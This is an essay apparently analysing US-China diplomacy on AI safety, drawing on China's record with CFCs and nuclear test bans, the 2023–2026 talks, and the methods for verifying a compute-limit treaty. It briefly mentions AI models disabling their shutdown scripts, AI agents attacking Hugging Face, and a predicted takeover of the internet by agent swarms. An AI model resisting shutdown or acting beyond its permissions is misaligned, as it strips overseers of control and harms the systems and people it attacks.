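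Emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, began to rise again after 2012. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) traced much of the rise to China. Stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan had recorded growing spikes when polluted air passed over them, while stations outside Asia had not. The researchers used weather data to simulate where the air had come from and traced the emissions mainly to Shandong, Hebei and the provinces around them, as they describe in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*.

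Eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more of a banned, ozone-destroying CFC each year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. That was 40% to 60% of the global increase, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. The study couldn't identify the industry responsible, but journalists and campaigners had reported that foam manufacturers were using the gas illegally. Chinese authorities had already closed some of the plants, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*.

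Emissions then fell quickly. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021) found that by 2019 they had returned to their earlier level of about 5,000 tonnes a year. The same stations that had detected the increase also measured the fall.

In this case public evidence seems to have moved Beijing. But Beijing only had to enforce a ban it had already accepted, against small companies, over a chemical with good substitutes. The increase also went on for years before anybody traced it. The Conversation (2019) blamed gaps in the monitoring network and called for more stations. Companies had cheated because it was profitable, even though Beijing had no obvious wish to cheat.

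### Nuclear tests

On 25 July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. China had no bomb yet but was close to building one. Six days later it rejected the treaty and instead proposed a summit to abolish all nuclear weapons, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*.

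China's envoy in Warsaw told the American ambassador that the treaty was a fraud, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State*. He said it would help the nuclear powers "consolidate their nuclear monopoly" because it let the United States keep making bombs and testing them underground while restricting other countries. Beijing had also warned Moscow not to accept limits on China's behalf, according to a document in the Wilson Center Digital Archive.

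China tested its first nuclear bomb on 16 October 1964, and again proposed a summit on abolishing nuclear weapons. It kept testing them in the atmosphere until 1980, although any country could measure the fallout.

Chinese state media responded in a clearly similar way to calls for slower AI in 2026. Beijing also showed in 1964 that a government can ask for a sweeping global agreement on nuclear weapons while building them.

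The complaint about monopoly had some basis, even if it was also propaganda. The three powers had run hundreds of tests and were asking others not to start. A Chinese leader who sincerely feared nuclear war could still have thought China would be safer with a bomb than without one.

By the 1990s Beijing's position had changed, and it joined the other powers in negotiating a treaty to ban all nuclear tests. On 29 July 1996 it carried out another test and announced that it would stop testing from 30 July. *Call for nuclear test ban treaty* (Hinman, 1996) quotes campaigners who doubted that this test would be the last. On 24 September China became the second country to sign the treaty, after the United States.

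China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that China has kept its moratorium on nuclear testing for 30 years. American officials have questioned whether it has kept strictly to zero yield. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty still isn't in force, and neither China nor the United States has ratified it. But China has let the treaty organisation certify monitoring stations in Lanzhou and Guangzhou.

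The ministry says that China stopped testing in response to calls from countries without nuclear weapons. That may be partly true, because China liked to present itself as a friend of the developing world, and by 1996 it was the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers still testing. But it had also carried out 45 tests and had a working arsenal. It held the last test hours before the moratorium, which suggests that Beijing wanted to finish its programme first. By then India, rather than China, was complaining about pressure from the nuclear powers.

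### What moved Beijing

| Decision | What China had to give up | What seems to have moved it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusing the 1963 test ban | The chance to build a bomb | It was behind and feared a permanent monopoly |
| Joining the Montreal Protocol in 1991 | A cheap chemical | Money, extra time and the cost of staying out, on top of the evidence |
| Signing the 1996 test ban | Further tests | It had caught up enough, the other powers had stopped, and its reputation was at stake |
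| Closing illegal CFC-11 plants before and during 2019 | The profits of some small companies | Public evidence and embarrassment |
| Helping to track 2024 YR4 in 2025 | Almost nothing | Evidence it could check itself, and prestige |

In these cases, evidence alone was enough only when Beijing had little to lose by acting on it. When Beijing had to give up something it valued, it wanted compensation or waited until it no longer needed the thing. The United States acted similarly on nuclear tests, conducting far more than China before it agreed to stop.

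If the same pattern held for AI, offering Beijing something would probably work better than warning it. But the ozone fund is hard to copy. A factory that receives equipment for making a harmless gas can't easily use it to make more CFCs. In AI, China most wants chips, which it could use to train the systems that an agreement is supposed to prevent. Access to medical discoveries or to models that both sides had tested would be a safer offer, though it might be less attractive.

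The test bans are also a problem for Americans who want a larger lead before they slow down. If China signs agreements only after it has caught up, a larger American lead makes agreement less likely. By 1996 China had run less than a twentieth as many tests as the United States, so catching up may mean having enough to feel secure rather than being equal. Nobody knows how much AI capability would be enough, and a country that feared the leader would win permanently might never feel secure in second place.

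Two treaties are too few to establish a pattern. China made these decisions over six decades under very different leaders, so Mao's refusal in 1963 is weak evidence of what Xi would do. Both examples involve treaties that China eventually signed, but it has stayed out of others, such as the 1997 landmine ban, which the United States hasn't joined either.

No Chinese leader expected to die because China kept making CFCs or testing bombs. Ozone loss was gradual, and nuclear weapons seemed to make the country safer. So these cases can't refute the claim that leaders would act to save their own lives. They do suggest that Beijing would first ask whether AI was a danger like the asteroid, which nobody could use, or a weapon like the bomb, which other countries already had. TC260's account of models that disable their shutdown scripts supports the asteroid comparison, but Chen Yixin's list of six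 risks, with its hackers, spies and foreign powers, is closer to how China reasoned about the bomb in 1963.

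## What talks and proposals have produced, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023 the United States and China have signed an international declaration on AI safety, agreed that people should control nuclear weapons, and held at least two rounds of official talks about AI. They have also promised to set up a way to tell each other about serious incidents. Neither government has committed to slowing down, and there is no public sign that either has formally asked the other to.

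| Date | Occasion | What the two governments agreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England | To study the risks of frontier AI and cooperate on them, along with 26 other countries and the European Union |
| May 2024 | Talks in Geneva | Nothing |
| November 2024 | Joe Biden and Xi in Lima | That humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
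| May 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | To start an official dialogue on AI |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi in Washington | To hold another round of the dialogue in or before November and set up a channel for AI incidents |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | According to Bessent, that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI |

### From Bletchley to Beijing

In the Bletchley Declaration, governments accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. They promised to study the dangers together, but each remained free to choose its own policies and to fund larger training runs. Still, by signing, China's government acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm ten months before TC260 published its first framework.

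The Geneva talks went badly because the two sides wanted to discuss different things. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to talk about the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls.

The Biden administration had struggled to get even that far. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a former American official recalls that Beijing at first gave the proposed talks "a cold shoulder", partly because it was unhappy about export controls. The official says it agreed after realising that the world expected the two most powerful countries to lead, and that talking had little downside. If the official is right, Beijing joined because it had little to lose, so its participation is a poor guide to how it would respond to a request for a real sacrifice.

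*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a briefing in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, credits the Geneva talks with producing the agreement on nuclear weapons six months later. That agreement is useful, but neither government was publicly planning to let AI launch its nuclear missiles, and both can still use AI in everything that leads up to a launch decision. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. He would rather the two countries agree on red lines and detailed methods for assessing risks, then bring in Britain, France and Russia.

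Washington lost interest after Trump returned to office. In September 2025 his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to impose central control over AI. China wants the UN to have the leading role. The disagreement is partly about who should make the rules, and a government that rejects a UN regulator could still sign a treaty with its main rival. Concordia AI reports that in October, at a meeting beside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in South Korea, Xi told Trump that their countries had "good prospects for cooperation" in AI and other fields.

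Official talks resumed only after Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. China's announcement of the new dialogue gave no details of what it would cover. Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists. Two governments can share that aim while racing each other, because it restricts only third parties. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, spoke more broadly, saying that the two sides should "check brakes before setting off", though this still implies that both will go ahead.

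Chinese scholars were more hopeful about small steps than large ones. Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and suggested exchanges on testing, joint exercises and a way to communicate about incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted both countries to share test methods and accident reports, but wrote that China would not accept rules "defined unilaterally by the US". The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, warned that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. In Concordia AI's summaries, none of them proposes slowing AI development.

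### China's own version of the objection

Bessent expected the dialogue to begin within four to eight weeks, but it took about 18. Meanwhile, Chinese state media began to attach conditions. Trivium China's *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions* (2026) describes a People's Daily commentary of 1 June that began warmly, then turned to what Beijing wanted. Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026) reports that four days later foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said AI should not become "an arena of confrontation" and was not the exclusive domain of major countries.

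The terms became stricter at the end of August. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) describes a post by Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. The account argued that before any "substantive" talks, Washington must prove that its own AI companies are subject to the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits.

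This post is more or less a "but America" objection, a doubt that American companies would follow the rules Americans want China to follow. The doubt is reasonable, because the federal government has opposed even the states' attempts to regulate frontier AI. But Chinese companies would struggle to meet the same standard, since they publish so few safety results. Because the post appeared on social media, Beijing could drop the condition without embarrassment, and it held the talks anyway three weeks later.

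### Amodei's proposal and the replies

On 12 September 2026, twelve days before Xi was due to meet Trump in Washington, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the Los Angeles Times, he predicted that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers agreed to slow down. He wrote that a worldwide slowdown "will require cooperation with China", but that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger".

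Amodei therefore wanted democracies to slow by no more than their lead allows, while making it harder for China to catch up. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and the remote use of foreign data centres.

The slowdown in Amodei's plan depends on the chip controls, because a longer lead allows a longer slowdown. But to Chinese readers, the plan meant accepting fewer chips now in the hope of a later slowdown that might leave China permanently in second place.

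On 13 September, Trump played down calls for the government to slow AI development, saying the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins." The same day, a Global Times editorial called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China.

The two Chinese ministries responded on 14 September. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said everyone should work together on AI, and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. The commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Stan points out that the ministry was treating one executive's personal blog post as White House policy.

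The Global Times also interviewed three researchers. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, argued that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people describe AI as deciding national security. His argument helps explain why the commerce ministry took an essay by Amodei, a businessman, so seriously.

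Some in China were already suspicious of Anthropic's motives in June, when Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed to sell shares, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, days before it called on laboratories to slow down or pause. Amodei could be right about the danger even if Anthropic had a commercial motive. But a government that can't easily measure the danger will consider who is describing it and what they would gain.

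### Did Beijing refuse to slow down?

In the remarks quoted by the Los Angeles Times, Guo talks about fearmongering, confrontation and competition, and doesn't mention how fast anyone should develop AI. The newspaper described Beijing as "hitting back", but the quotes don't show that China refused to slow down.

One reading is that Beijing won't slow down and politely avoided the subject. This fits much of its conduct: TC260 calls innovation the first priority, top leaders want faster development, and Guo could have said that China was willing to discuss the pace of AI on fair terms, but didn't. According to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*, he opened that day's session by promoting Xi's plans for an open-source AI community that would spread AI among the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies.

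The other reading is that the reply can't show whether Beijing would slow down, because Amodei had tied his offer to containing China. Even a Chinese leader who was privately terrified of superintelligence might reject a plan that promised to hold China back. Amodei also could not speak for his government, and Trump had dismissed the idea a day earlier. If Guo had welcomed it, he would have made a concession to a company that couldn't give him anything in return.

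Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, a research and cultural organisation in New York, described the difficulty as Beijing sees it. If the United States wants China's help with frontier safety while cutting off its access to frontier compute, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" She thinks each country wants to avoid depending on technology the other controls.

The worked example of a race shows why an agreement's terms matter so much. Suppose Beijing thinks it has an even chance of winning, and that an enforceable agreement would cut the risk of catastrophe to a quarter of what it would be in a race. If the agreement kept the two sides' chances equal, Beijing should prefer it whatever the risk. But if it left America so far ahead that China had only a 10% chance of eventually winning, Beijing should accept only if it thought a race carried a risk of catastrophe above about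 10%. If Beijing put that risk at 5%, its expected payoff would be −5 from racing and about −9 from the agreement.

The United States has the same problem in reverse. A president who puts the risk at 5% and America's chance of winning at 80% would expect +0.7 from racing and about −1.3 from an agreement that made the two sides level. So there may be no terms both governments would accept when they think the danger is small, though if both think it is large, they can still prefer a deal while disagreeing about who should be ahead.

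Beijing's cold reply is therefore weak evidence that it would refuse an enforceable halt. Suppose an observer had put the chance that it would accept one at 30%. If a government willing to accept a halt would still have rejected Amodei's plan 80% of the time, and an unwilling one 95% of the time, the reply should lower the observer's estimate only to about 27%.

### The September agreement

Eleven days after rejecting Amodei's essay, Beijing agreed to keep talking about AI. US and Chinese trade teams, led by Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, met in New York and Washington on 20–23 September. After the first day, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) added one sentence about AI to its account of the trade talks. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, China's commerce ministry later said this had been the first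 session of the AI dialogue. Some reports instead called the November round the first session.

The two governments published separate texts after Xi's state visit, which ended on 25 September. The American one is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), a fact sheet that Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints almost word for word. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese text beside it. The commitments are nearly identical:

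- **A dialogue.** The two countries will "exchange views on risks and benefits". The Americans said the next exchange would happen by November and the Chinese said it would happen in November.
- **A channel.** They will set up a bilateral communication channel for incidents.

The two texts differ mainly in what they call the technology. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout, while the American one uses "SI", for "super intelligence", and adds that both leaders agreed to use the term. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said only that it attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording. So the name "Super Intelligence Dialogue" does not mean that either leader agreed to discuss superintelligence in the usual sense.

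Neither text limits training, sets a threshold for stopping or provides for inspection. The two AI items come last in the White House's list of results, after items such as coal and tariffs.

Economic officials are in charge of the dialogue, which could help or hurt it. Bessent and He already know each other and are senior enough to speak for their leaders. But if the trade truce collapsed, the AI talks might collapse too, and tariff negotiators will probably treat safety and chips as concessions to trade.

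In May, Bessent described the purpose of the talks as keeping powerful models from non-state actors. By late September, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, he also wanted to discuss how to respond to autonomous agents that nobody could control. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face between those dates. The attack may be why he widened the agenda, but it did not change what his government was willing to give up.

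### What counts as an incident

Much of the press compared the new channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. That comparison should also lower expectations. A hotline can stop an accident from turning into a war, but both superpowers went on building nuclear weapons for decades after they set theirs up.

That would still be worth having. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks what would happen if AI agents from one country got into sensitive infrastructure in the other. He doesn't see how either government could currently assure the other that the intrusion wasn't a deliberate attack. Such a misunderstanding looks especially dangerous if Katzke and Futerman are right that a country that expects to lose the race already has a reason to strike first.

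Nobody has said publicly what would trigger a warning, and it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Experts who spoke to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, would include an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

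The attack on Hugging Face would meet Triolo's threshold but perhaps not Chan's. A low threshold would produce more warnings and more practice, and researchers might learn how often such incidents happen. But it would also require each government to admit to many embarrassing failures, which would give officials more reason to keep quiet.

Triolo adds that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, because it can't pass on incidents it doesn't know about. China may be closer to ready, since its companies must already report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities. The channel would also need technical staff, but as late as 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who they would be or what would happen after an alert.

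### November and the Shenzhen meeting

In the second week of November, Bessent said at a dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that AI would be a focus of talks at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. According to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026), he hoped to build the warning channel with China and to exchange standards for testing large models. The Straits Times reports that he expected to share "best practices" for testing advanced models before their release and for keeping human judgement in command.

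Sharing test methods goes further than exchanging views. If both governments tested models in the same way, each would find it easier to believe the other's results, and they could later agree on what result should stop a release. But Bessent proposed only sharing the methods, so a developer could still release a model after a good test gave an alarming result.

On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the United States tightened its chip rules. CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* reports that the new rules are meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres outside China. Amodei had asked for action on this in September. Chinese companies still train many of their frontier models this way, so the rules could slow them considerably if the United States enforces them. China threatened countermeasures on 17 November.

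The timing supports Lee's complaint that America wants cooperation on safety while it restricts compute. Yet the meeting went ahead on 19 November and was friendly. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that it lasted an hour and that the Chinese account did not mention chips. So export controls have not stopped the two governments from talking. It is much less clear that they could agree to give up anything important while the controls remain.

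Xi told Trump that the two countries should cooperate more closely to prevent AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. He had said much the same in Shanghai in July. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which he called "almost completely good", but he added that "we have to be careful."

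Bessent later told CNBC that the leaders had newly agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this was not in any written statement after the meeting. If Bessent described it correctly, it extends the 2024 agreement from nuclear weapons to all military decisions. But "involved" could mean that an officer studies the evidence and decides, or that an officer has five seconds to approve a machine's recommendation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, points out that China's armed forces want AI because it would let them decide faster than their enemies.

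The incident channel seems to have made little progress. In September the governments said they had agreed to establish it. After Shenzhen, the Straits Times described an agreement in principle "to explore" a way for the governments to notify each other, with its scope and operation still unclear. The difference may only reflect a reporter's more cautious wording, but both leaders would presumably have wanted to announce a working channel.

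Both governments had promised a session of the dialogue in November, but there seems to be no public report of a separate one. The Shenzhen meeting may have served as that session, since Bessent had said AI would be discussed there. China's commerce ministry did announce that officials had held the first meeting of the new Board of Trade by video on 13 November. Trump and Xi also planned to meet at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, but the record to the end of November does not show what they hoped to agree there on AI.

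### Whether chips could buy an agreement

American specialists disagree about whether export controls prevent a deal or make one possible. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks Beijing won't negotiate on AI safety in good faith. His *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* recommends a narrow dialogue and "maximum pressure" on export controls, which he considers the only way to change Beijing's calculations. He told a panel discussion that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, and that this makes cooperation harder.

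His argument has some logic. A country that expects to overtake its rival has little reason to freeze the race, and losing its chips might persuade it that it can't win. But China signed a nuclear test ban only after it had caught up enough to feel secure, so pressure could instead make Beijing more determined to build its own chips before it signs anything.

The record of the talks doesn't settle this. American controls have tightened for much of the period since 2022, while Beijing has become more willing to talk. That would fit McGuire's theory, but the former official in ChinaTalk gives other reasons for the change and says the controls contributed to Beijing's earlier reluctance.

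The alternative is "chips for safety", in which America would relax its chip controls in return for Chinese promises about safety. But China could break its promises at any time, and America couldn't take back the chips it had already delivered. If America sold China a million chips in exchange for a slowdown, China would still have them when the slowdown ended and could use them to race faster than before.

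Rented compute would be easier to trade. If a Chinese company trains its models in a Malaysian data centre run by an American company, the operator can see roughly how much compute the Chinese company uses and cut it off if it breaks the agreement. Washington could offer access a month at a time and stop as soon as China broke the terms. This wouldn't undo training already finished, and Beijing would dislike depending on access that America could cut off. But the November rules restrict this kind of access, so they reduce the supply of the one form of compute that America could offer and later withdraw. They would be more useful in a negotiation if Washington said what China could do to have them lifted.

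### A slowdown that neither government has offered

The claim that nobody could persuade Beijing to hold back has not been properly tested, because no government has made Beijing an offer. The Biden administration wanted to talk about risks, and the Trump administration wants warnings about accidents. Calls for a slower pace have come from people, such as Amodei, who can't make an offer on either government's behalf.

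CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said at the Washington summit that AI must develop under human control. This also fits badly with the usual picture of a worried America facing a reckless China. Xi's statement, like earlier speeches, commits him to little. But anyone who says that America would slow down if China agreed has to explain why Trump dismisses the risk.

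American opinion could change. Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, once bought an advertisement telling Trump to win the "AI War". But in an essay on 22 November, he wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter and more capable than people. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development.

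Beijing deserves some suspicion as well, because it hasn't publicly proposed a mutual slowdown either. It would lose almost nothing by doing so, since Trump would probably refuse and China would look like the responsible power. It made a similar gesture over nuclear weapons in 1963. China may be silent on slowing AI because it fears someone might accept, or because it doesn't want to support warnings it has called fearmongering. The first reason would be worse for the prospects of a treaty, since a government can change its language more easily than its aims.

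A fairer test would be a formal American offer to slow down together, with inspections and no new chip controls attached. Suppose a government willing to halt would reject that offer 20% of the time and an unwilling one 90% of the time. A refusal should then cut the observer's estimate of the chance that Beijing is willing from 30% to about 9%, compared with 27% after the reply to Amodei. It would also make the "but China" objection far stronger than it is now. Acceptance would raise the estimate to about 77%, though Beijing might still hope to cheat.

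The incident channel could provide a smaller test much sooner. Warning a rival about an accident means admitting a failure the rival might never have traced. If a Chinese company's AI agents broke into an American hospital's computers and Beijing called Washington within hours, it would be accepting embarrassment for the sake of safety. Washington would be doing the same if it called first about an attack by American AI agents.

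## Whether an agreement could be checked

Even if someone persuaded Beijing to hold back, Beijing and Washington might suspect each other of cheating. Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. It matters most when both countries want restraint but neither trusts the other, as in an assurance game.

The worked example of a race gives a rough idea of how reliable inspections must be. The more dangerous both sides think AI is, the more gaps in an inspection system they can tolerate. Suppose inspectors have a 50% chance of catching a cheating rival early enough for the other country to join the race on equal terms. If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, a country can hold back as long as its rival is less than 75% likely to race, compared with 60% without inspectors. If the risk is 10%, the same inspectors raise the limit only from 10% to 18%. They would need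 a 90% chance of success to raise it to 53%.

A government that isn't persuaded of catastrophic risk needs to be deterred from cheating as well as reassured that the other side is complying. If Beijing put the risk of catastrophe at 5%, it would gain by cheating unless it expected at least a 47% chance of being caught in time. This would be true even if it were sure that America was holding back.

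Distrust already affects policy. American and Chinese lawmakers both seem to have backed away from stricter AI rules for fear of falling behind the other country, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND.

### Counting chips and finding data centres

Most proposals limit training compute, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge what a model will be able to do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty written for MIRI. It would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any group of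 chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a declared data centre. People could keep using existing models.

Checking an agreement would start with counting new chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make nearly all the fast memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that this would work today, partly because governments could stop production if tracking failed.

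Checking an agreement would be harder politically. Inspectors would need to enter factories in mainland China, because Huawei's supply chain is growing, and in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own. Scher and colleagues suggest copying a nuclear arrangement under which Taiwan accepts international inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Inspectors also have to find the chips that already exist. Researchers at Epoch AI locate large data centres from satellite images, building permits and company statements. A data centre above about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 H100s, needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building its size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a computer program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. They caution that the 10-megawatt figure comes from that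 one study and that intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records can also help, though a factory may use as much power as a data centre.

Inspectors then visit the sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now but too labour-intensive for continuous monitoring. Cameras and seals can cover the time between visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites.

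### Confirming what the chips do

Checking an agreement is the hardest step, because the same chips can train a model or run it for users. Inspectors can easily confirm that a data centre is switched off. But if it is running, they have to distinguish permitted work from a forbidden training run, preferably without seeing the operator's secrets.

In one method, the operator declares every job its chips run. Inspectors rerun a sample of the work on computers that both sides trust and check whether the results match. They also use power meters to estimate the chips' total work. If they estimate 100 units of work for a month and the declared jobs account for 70, the operator has to explain the other 30.

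Another method is to limit the speed of the connections between chips. Training a large model usually requires chips to exchange much more data than answering users' questions does, so slow connections could make large training runs impractical while chatbots kept working. MIRI's earlier survey, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), describes this approach as relatively promising but says the whole research field is at an early stage.

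Much of the newest work still consists of collecting data. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), a researcher recorded the electric current that an Nvidia H200 drew while training models, running them and doing other work. Some recordings include training hidden inside declared use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre's computers and the outside world. Inspectors would still have to interpret this raw evidence.

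| Step | What works now | What is still missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count new chips | Tracking output from a few manufacturers | Access to Chinese factories |
| Find data centres | Satellites and power records for sites above about 10 megawatts | Reliable ways to find small or deliberately hidden sites |
| Inspect them | Visits, cameras and seals | Enough inspectors, and permission to enter |
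| Confirm what chips do | Checking that they are switched off | Proven tools that distinguish permitted work from forbidden training and protect secrets |

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check an agreement. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could get around all three until researchers make substantial progress. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. Governments could use these almost immediately, but nobody knows how well they would work.

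Whistleblowers would probably help Beijing detect violations more than they would help Washington. A Chinese engineer who told journalists about a secret project would be taking a much greater risk than an American engineer who did the same. Anyone who raises the "but China" objection could fairly say that the same rules would expose America more than China.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from Oxford University, is more optimistic about the technology. It proposes installing monitoring hardware in data centres and analysing the results privately in a separate data centre that both sides have verified. It concludes that, even on pessimistic assumptions, governments could check compliance with rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Scher and colleagues allow two to five years for chip security features that could withstand a capable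 state.

That may be too slow. If the danger is as close as Amodei thinks, a treaty would have to start with the methods that work now. Under the MIRI draft, when inspectors can't establish what chips are doing, the operator must switch them off. The agreement that governments could check soonest might therefore be the most expensive, because it could shut down ordinary AI services as well as training.

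### How visible a frontier training run is

Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took 246 million H100-hours to train, equivalent to 100,000 H100 chips running for about 102 days. The company's public statements about the training were vague, however. Each chip draws up to 700 watts. The rest of the computing hardware roughly doubles that, and cooling and power conversion add another fifth, but average power use during training is about three-quarters of the maximum. The average is therefore about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, or nearly 130 megawatts for the whole run.

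A single data centre of that size would be more than 12 times as large as the ones satellites can reliably detect. The next frontier model should be even harder to hide, because the power needed for the largest runs has grown 2.2-fold each year, according to Epoch AI, which expects it to reach 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. A developer could split a run between several places, and Google DeepMind has already trained models across more than one campus. But splitting a run doesn't reduce the total number of chips it needs, so inspectors who had counted the chips could still notice that many were missing.

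MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ calculations is about one five-hundredth of the 5 × 10²⁶ that Epoch AI attributes to Grok 4, so a training run could break the limit and still be far smaller than Grok 4's. The table shows what a hidden data centre could do, using MIRI's figures for the limit and Epoch AI's for Grok 4. MIRI assumes somewhat faster chip speeds than Epoch AI does.

| Hidden H100s | Time to pass MIRI's limit | Time to repeat Grok 4's training | MIRI's view of finding them |
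| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 102 days | Easy |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 2.8 years | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 28 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | 281 years | Possibly quite difficult |

Whether inspectors could catch a forbidden training run depends heavily on what the treaty forbids. A secret site with 1,000 chips couldn't realistically repeat Grok 4's training, but it could break MIRI's limit in under two weeks. A treaty that only stopped countries from going beyond today's largest models would be much easier to check, but it would leave less margin for error if someone found a way to make a dangerous model with less compute.

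### Shrinking runs and missing chips

Better algorithms are the most serious long-term problem for inspectors. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 11,000 in two years and 3,700 in three, and satellites might miss a data centre that small. Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed to about a seventh.

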